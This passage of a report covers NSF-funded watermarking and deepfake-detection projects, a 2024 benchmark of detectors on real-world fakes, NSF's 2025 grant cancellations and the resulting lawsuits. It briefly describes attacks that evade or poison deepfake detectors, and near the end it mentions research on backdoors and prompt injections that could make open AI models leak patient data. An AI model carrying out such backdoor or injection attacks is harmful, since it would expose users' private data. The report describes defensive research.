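The team plans to write laboratory exercises on the theory of watermarks, watermarking algorithms and ways of testing how robust watermarks are. It will release them on a public system called the Open-Watermark-Platform. Students could, for example, add a watermark to a text, paraphrase the text and check whether the detector still finds the watermark. The abstract does not describe the individual exercises or how the team will measure what students learn.

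Penn State's share of this collaborative award is $190,000. SaTC's budget limits for education projects leave at most $310,000 for its partners.

### DeepDetect: learning to recognise new forgeries

Most deepfake detectors learn from large collections of labelled examples, so they may fail on fakes made with a newer method. By the time researchers have gathered enough examples to retrain them, forgers may have switched methods again. Dan Lin at the University of Missouri and Liyue Fan at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte set out to shorten that delay with a detector they named DeepDetect.

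A 2020 SaTC Medium award funded the project. Route Fifty's *Real-time deepfake detection that keeps getting better* reports a budget of nearly $1.2 million over four years. The researchers wanted a detector that could start from a few examples and keep learning as new forgery methods appeared. They also planned a mobile app to warn people about deepfakes in their social media feeds.

In *Self-Learning and Self-Evolving Detection of Altered, Deceptive Images and Videos*, Lin and Fan gave the original grant numbers as 2027398 and 2027114. Vanderbilt University's award of the same title lists Lin as the leader under a newer number, 2243161. Lin probably moved to Vanderbilt and took the Missouri part of the project along.

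*Developing Self-evolving Deepfake Detectors Against AI Attacks* closely matches the project's aims and probably came from it. The paper covers attacks that make small changes to a fake image to hide the signs a detector looks for, and attacks that plant misleading examples in the detector's training data. The second threat is especially serious for DeepDetect, because a detector that keeps learning gives attackers repeated chances to mislead it. The paper proposes a design for a complete system, which is still some way from a tested product.

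### Lyu's award: acting before the fake exists

Siwei Lyu at the University at Buffalo leads a SaTC Small project, award 2153112, that goes beyond detection. Its abstract sets out four lines of work:

- Protecting detectors from attackers who disguise their fakes. For each image or video, the system would choose a detector at random from an unlimited set, so that an attacker could not prepare for a particular one.
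- Working out which model made a given deepfake, as a step towards finding its author.
- Altering the images from which a forger's model learns, so that its fakes carry a recognisable trace.
- Altering those images in a way that damages the model's training, so that it learns more slowly and produces poor fakes.

The last two could protect a person before any fake exists, which DeepDetect cannot do, but only if the forger's source pictures include the altered ones. Someone with hundreds of unaltered photographs already online would get little protection, and a forger might be able to remove the alterations before training. A detector can examine any file without such preparation, though people may already have seen the fake by then.

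*Combating AI Synthesized Fake Media Beyond Detection* (Lyu, 2022) describes the team's DeepFake-o-meter, a free, open-source website that brings together detection methods from different researchers for public use. Lyu also planned to work with the New York State Assembly on laws about synthetic media and to design a university course on media forensics.

The University at Buffalo's *Combating AI Synthesized Media Beyond Detection* lists the project as running from October 1, 2022 to September 30, 2026, with $614,723 in funding. Another University at Buffalo page lists $500,000. The larger figure exceeds the $600,000 limit for Small projects, so NSF may have added money after the original award. If the project ended on schedule, its public outcomes report is due by late January 2027.

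Design Informatics Lab's *Ren and colleagues received an NSF cybersecurity award to counter DeepFake* (2021) describes a related project, begun that year, on tracing generated media to the model that made it and on training such models with private data from several owners. SaTC probably funded the project, but this is unconfirmed.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Published accuracy figures for deepfake detectors are often close to perfect, but they usually come from research datasets with a limited range of forgery methods. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had encountered online. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, both genuine and fake, from 88 websites. Social media users, or users of the non-profit detection site TrueMedia.org, had flagged each item as possibly fake in 2024.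 Camp.org funded the work, which was separate from the SaTC awards.

The researchers first tested nine open-source detectors, three for each type of media. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They then retrained the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors.

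| | Average AUC on the original test data | Average AUC on the 2024 material | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Without retraining, the open-source detectors were little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their detailed scores match the audio and image figures but show a fall of about 41% for video.

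The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because people tend to submit items they can't judge for themselves. But the labelling method probably inflates the commercial detectors' results on audio. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They also estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, but they base this on how often their own labellers agreed, not on a separate test.

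Many of the errors involved fakes that differ from those in research datasets. Before retraining, accuracy on videos was 31% lower when only some of the faces were fake. Even after retraining, background music lowered accuracy on audio by about 18%. The best commercial image detector was almost always right when it labeled an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

The retraining results support DeepDetect's basic idea, since video and audio detectors improved greatly after retraining on current fakes. The results also show how difficult it is to learn from a few examples. The video detectors were retrained on about 27 hours of new material, while the image detectors had fewer than 1,200 pictures and their average AUC rose by only 4.5%.

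## Cancelled awards and changes to the programme since April 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF published new funding priorities and began cancelling existing awards, including some for research on deepfake detection. *Statement of NSF priorities* (Panchanathan, 2025) deals mainly with efforts to bring more people into science. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, wrote that these efforts must be open to all Americans and must not "preference some groups at the expense of others".

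NSF said in a list of questions and answers on the same page that it would no longer support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or malinformation (roughly, true material put in a misleading context) that "could be used to infringe" Americans' protected speech and advance a preferred view on matters of public debate. NSF based this on a January 20, 2025 presidential order on free speech.

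NSF's answer did not mention deepfakes, and NSF named AI among the administration's priorities. It also told applicants there was no list of words to avoid. In 2022, NSF had taken almost the opposite view of the subject, warning in a letter inviting SaTC proposals that "wide-spread distortions of the truth" undermined trust in democratic institutions and scientific evidence.

### How NSF cancelled the awards

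According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, NSF staff normally look for evidence that researchers have broken an award's terms before ending it, and the researchers can appeal. NSF does not usually end an award because the agency's priorities have changed.

NSF sent cancellation emails on April 18 and 25 and May 2, 9 and 15, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes the emails, which were mostly identical, in *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* (2025). NSF told each recipient that it had "carefully and individually reviewed" every award, and that the cancelled ones no longer served "the program goals or agency priorities", a phrase from the federal rules on grants. It refused appeals on the grounds that it had accused nobody of misconduct, so there was nothing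 to dispute.

Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had been at NSF since April 14. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was responsible for the cancellations. A union branch complained that even the NSF officers managing the grants could not see how the decisions were made. Panchanathan, the NSF director, resigned on April 24.

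Education Week (2025) reported that NSF's leaders also told staff to screen new proposals for topics that might not fit the priorities, then on April 30 told them to pause all new awards "until further notice". NSF returned some proposals that outside experts had already reviewed. The pause was temporary, and SaTC's Penn State and Duke project on prompt injection started that October.

NSF waived the outcomes report for cancelled awards, so the only public record of a project that ended early may be its original abstract and any papers the researchers had time to publish.

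### How many awards NSF cancelled

The published totals cover all of NSF and depend on when and how each source counted. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that NSF cancelled 700 more grants on April 25, bringing the total above 1,100. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) used a list that later became Grant Witness, a volunteer database. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* gives a later figure from the same database, and *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) gives the database's estimate of the money lost.

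| Date | Source | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DOGE, quoted by Nextgov/FCW | 402 | $233 million in "savings" |
| April 2025 | Nextgov/FCW, from a spreadsheet | About 430 | $328 million |
| May 15, 2025 | Myers | More than 1,400 | More than $1 billion |
| August 29, 2025 | Physics Today | 1,552 | Not given here |
| September 10, 2025 | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia | About 1,600 | More than $1 billion |
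| June 16, 2026 | Scott | Not given here | $762 million unspent |

The first two rows differ by $95 million but only about 28 grants. At the average value in Nextgov/FCW's spreadsheet, 28 grants would be worth about $21 million. DOGE probably counted only unspent money, while the spreadsheet gave the full value of the awards.

The same distinction explains why the latest figure is below $1 billion. Scott counts what remained of each grant when NSF first disrupted it, and leaves out grants that NSF has since restored. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) had put the loss at $693 million. Scott attributes the new total to a change of method, so the increase does not mean that NSF cancelled another $69 million of research that spring.

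It is unclear how many of the cancelled grants came from SaTC. An undated table in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* lists 85 from the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million, out of 1,043 across NSF. Most of those 85 may be unrelated to security, and SaTC awards can also come from the social science and education directorates, which lost 266 and 417 grants. Nextgov/FCW counted nearly two dozen projects in a group that included disinformation research, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems and a cybersecurity scholarship programme. That group is closer to SaTC's subject matter but is not a count of SaTC awards.

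The number of cancelled awards on generated media is also unknown. Nextgov/FCW and The Tech both list deepfake detection among the subjects affected, but neither gives a figure.

### The Rochester deepfake project

The best-documented cancellation of deepfake research was at the Rochester Institute of Technology in New York. Myers reported that NSF had cancelled a grant there for a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photos, but did not give the grant's title or number.

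The most likely candidate is VARUNA, a media forensics platform for journalists and analysts. A user would load an image, recording or video, and VARUNA would run a preliminary analysis and suggest detection tools to try. It would explain what each tool could show, help the user decide which parts of the file to examine, and produce a report in numbers and plain text. The platform was meant to make existing detectors easier to choose and interpret, which matters because their accuracy varies so much between kinds of fake.

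According to RIT, NSF funded VARUNA through Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT), a programme on the ethical and social effects of new technology, rather than through SaTC. RIT received $1,125,000 of the $1.5 million award, and the University of Mississippi and Michigan State University shared the rest.

VARUNA has not been confirmed as the grant NSF cancelled. RIT's deepfake researchers have had other NSF awards, one of which could also fit Myers's description. Michigan State lost 13 NSF grants in the first two waves (The State News, *MSU loses 13 NSF grants in latest round of cuts*, 2025), but it is unclear whether its share of VARUNA was among them. RIT's page still describes the platform as in development.

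The wording of RIT's announcement has changed, however. A reprint in Forensic, a trade magazine, quotes project leader Matthew Wright as hoping to help media professionals "to effectively tackle misinformation". Those words are missing from the quotation on RIT's page. RIT may have removed them because of NSF's new priorities, but the date and reason for the change are unknown.

The SaTC deepfake awards probably fared better, if only because of their dates. DeepDetect's four-year award began in 2020 and should have ended before the cancellations unless NSF extended it. Siwei Lyu's project at Buffalo was more exposed because it was due to run until September 2026. There is no report that NSF cancelled it, but this is weak evidence that it survived, since NSF has not updated its public list of cancelled grants since June 2025 (Ross 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*).

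### The free-speech argument and its critics

Officials at NSF and other agencies argued that research on misinformation had led to the censorship of conservatives online. Myers found no evidence that any of the cancelled studies had led to such censorship, and the abstracts that The New York Times reviewed contained no calls to remove content. Researchers replied that officials were confusing the study of false information with social media companies' decisions about their own platforms.

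A deepfake detector could contribute to censorship if a platform used it to remove political satire made with AI, which is usually lawful, or a genuine video that the detector had wrongly flagged. But the same detector could help a bank recognise a cloned voice, which has nothing to do with public debate. NSF's test was whether research on misinformation "could be used" to infringe speech, and almost any tool for checking content could fail it. A broad reading of the test would also threaten the work on authenticity and provenance that SaTC's own solicitation invites.

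Biometric Update's *White House includes NSF research on deepfakes among threats to free speech* criticised the administration for apparently treating deepfake detection as disinformation research. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University who lost a grant, told Myers that the cuts would lead to "a vastly more polluted information environment".

Other researchers suspected that NSF had searched for particular words instead of judging each project. Eric Wustrow at the University of Colorado Boulder had studied ways to get round internet censorship in China and thought officials might have reacted to the word "censorship". Casey Fiesler, at the same university, lost a grant on teaching people about AI and told Miller and Zimmer (2025) that the word "misinformation" in the abstract might be the reason. Neither could be sure, because NSF's emails did not explain individual decisions.

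### Appeals, court rulings and reinstatements

Some researchers appealed anyway, according to the American Institute of Physics. Court records show that NSF denied at least one appeal in the summer of 2025. The lawsuits have had more effect, though mainly for researchers at the University of California.

In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered NSF to restore University of California researchers' grants that it had cancelled by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards by the end of the month. It suspended more grants at the university on July 30, and the judge ruled in *Thakur v. Trump* (N.D. Cal. 2025) that the order also covered long-term suspensions.

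The Supreme Court weakened the basis for that order in August 2025, in a case about health research grants. It indicated that claims to recover grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government. On May 26, 2026, the Ninth Circuit therefore reversed the part of the order that rested on the use of form letters, in *Thakur v. Trump*. It upheld reinstatement for grants that agencies had cancelled over diversity, equity and inclusion, because punishing researchers for a viewpoint probably violates the First Amendment.

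It is not clear that a University of California researcher who lost a deepfake grant over "misinformation" would benefit from this ruling. The judges list eight presidential orders but not the one on free speech, so the grant would probably fall into the form-letter group. The researcher could still argue that NSF had punished a viewpoint, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide that question for misinformation research. Chambers' *UC researcher plaintiffs file for class certification and summary judgment* reports that the plaintiffs asked the lower court in July 2026 for a final judgment.

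Scientific associations and a union separately sued NSF in Washington, D.C. Judge Jia Cobb refused to restore the grants while the case continued, but in March 2026 she let claims over NSF's change of priorities proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). Both sides asked for judgment that summer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* showed no decision as of early September, with final papers due on October 1.

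The broadest ruling came from Massachusetts on July 17, 2026, in a case brought by 20 states and others. *Court Declares Unlawful Federal Grant Terminations* (Hontos, Gillespie and Ashley, 2026) explains that the judge rejected the legal argument behind the mass cancellations and ruled that agencies may not end a grant because of priorities they adopted after awarding it. The states had not asked for grants to be reinstated, and the judge did not order it. The ruling may help researchers who sue for money, but the government could appeal, and it has proposed changing the rule the decision is based on.

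In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley for a different reason, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had cancelled two of these grants in 2025 and restored them under the court order. Ross notes that suspensions do not appear in public grant records, so an award listed as active may not be receiving any money.

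### SaTC in late 2026

NSF still accepts research proposals to SaTC, but it stopped accepting education proposals in July 2025. It directs education applicants to two other programmes. CyberAI Scholarship for Service offers up to $500,000 for new ways of teaching AI and cybersecurity, and up to $2.5 million for scholarships for students who agree to work in government. Computing Education Research funds studies of how people learn computing and AI. A team proposing something like Penn State's watermarking curriculum would now have to apply to one of these.

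The government's grants site still describes SaTC's education awards and an optional education plan of up to $50,000 within a research project. NSF's notice rules out "education-related proposals" in general, and it is unclear whether that affects these smaller plans.

NSF is also reorganising its calls for proposals. On August 17, 2026, it released 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion, some of which update core programmes to match its new structure, according to the University of Kentucky. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) does not list SaTC. The only call listed from the computing directorate is Expeditions in Computing, for ambitious projects that look at least a decade ahead. Its suggested topics include theories of how AI systems learn and how people can interpret them. Such work could support security research, but an ordinary project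 on prompt injection would be a poor fit.

On September 10, Brian Stone, who is performing the NSF director's duties, set out the wider plan in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone 2026). He wrote that NSF was consolidating and simplifying its calls. Discovery research would sit within the disciplines of a single directorate, and training programmes would form a separate portfolio. SaTC has already lost its education proposals, which fits the plan to separate training. Keeping research within a single directorate could be harder to reconcile with SaTC, because the programme spans four directorates and invites computer scientists and social scientists to work on the same problems.

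NSF 25-515 remains in force, and no replacement is known. Its expected budget is still $60 million a year, of which the 15 planned education awards would have used up to $7.5 million. NSF has not said whether the education money now goes to research, and its spending on SaTC since the pause is unknown.

Two projects announced in September 2026 show that funding for AI security is still available, though perhaps not from SaTC. Researchers at UT San Antonio will teach students to find and fix security flaws in AI-written code (Clayton, 2026, *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio*). The project's funding programme is unconfirmed, but CyberAI Scholarship for Service is a more likely NSF source than SaTC because the project centres on teaching.

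Indiana University has $1.18 million from NSF to study flaws in the open AI models that scientists use, according to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (Darth Sahara, 2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Sagar Samtani's team will identify the most popular models and map their weaknesses, then build tools that suggest safer alternatives and generate fixes. The team will test the tools with Jetstream2, an NSF cloud computing service for researchers. The threats include hidden backdoors and prompt injections that make a model leak patient data or unpublished work.

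The Indiana award is just under SaTC's $1.2 million limit, but its programme is also unconfirmed, and its focus on scientific computing could suit another part of NSF. Purdue University has a confirmed SaTC 2.0 award on a similar problem, worth $410,000 according to OpenGrants. Part of the work is a kind of family tree for open models, which would help users trace how a model has changed and detect illicit modifications.
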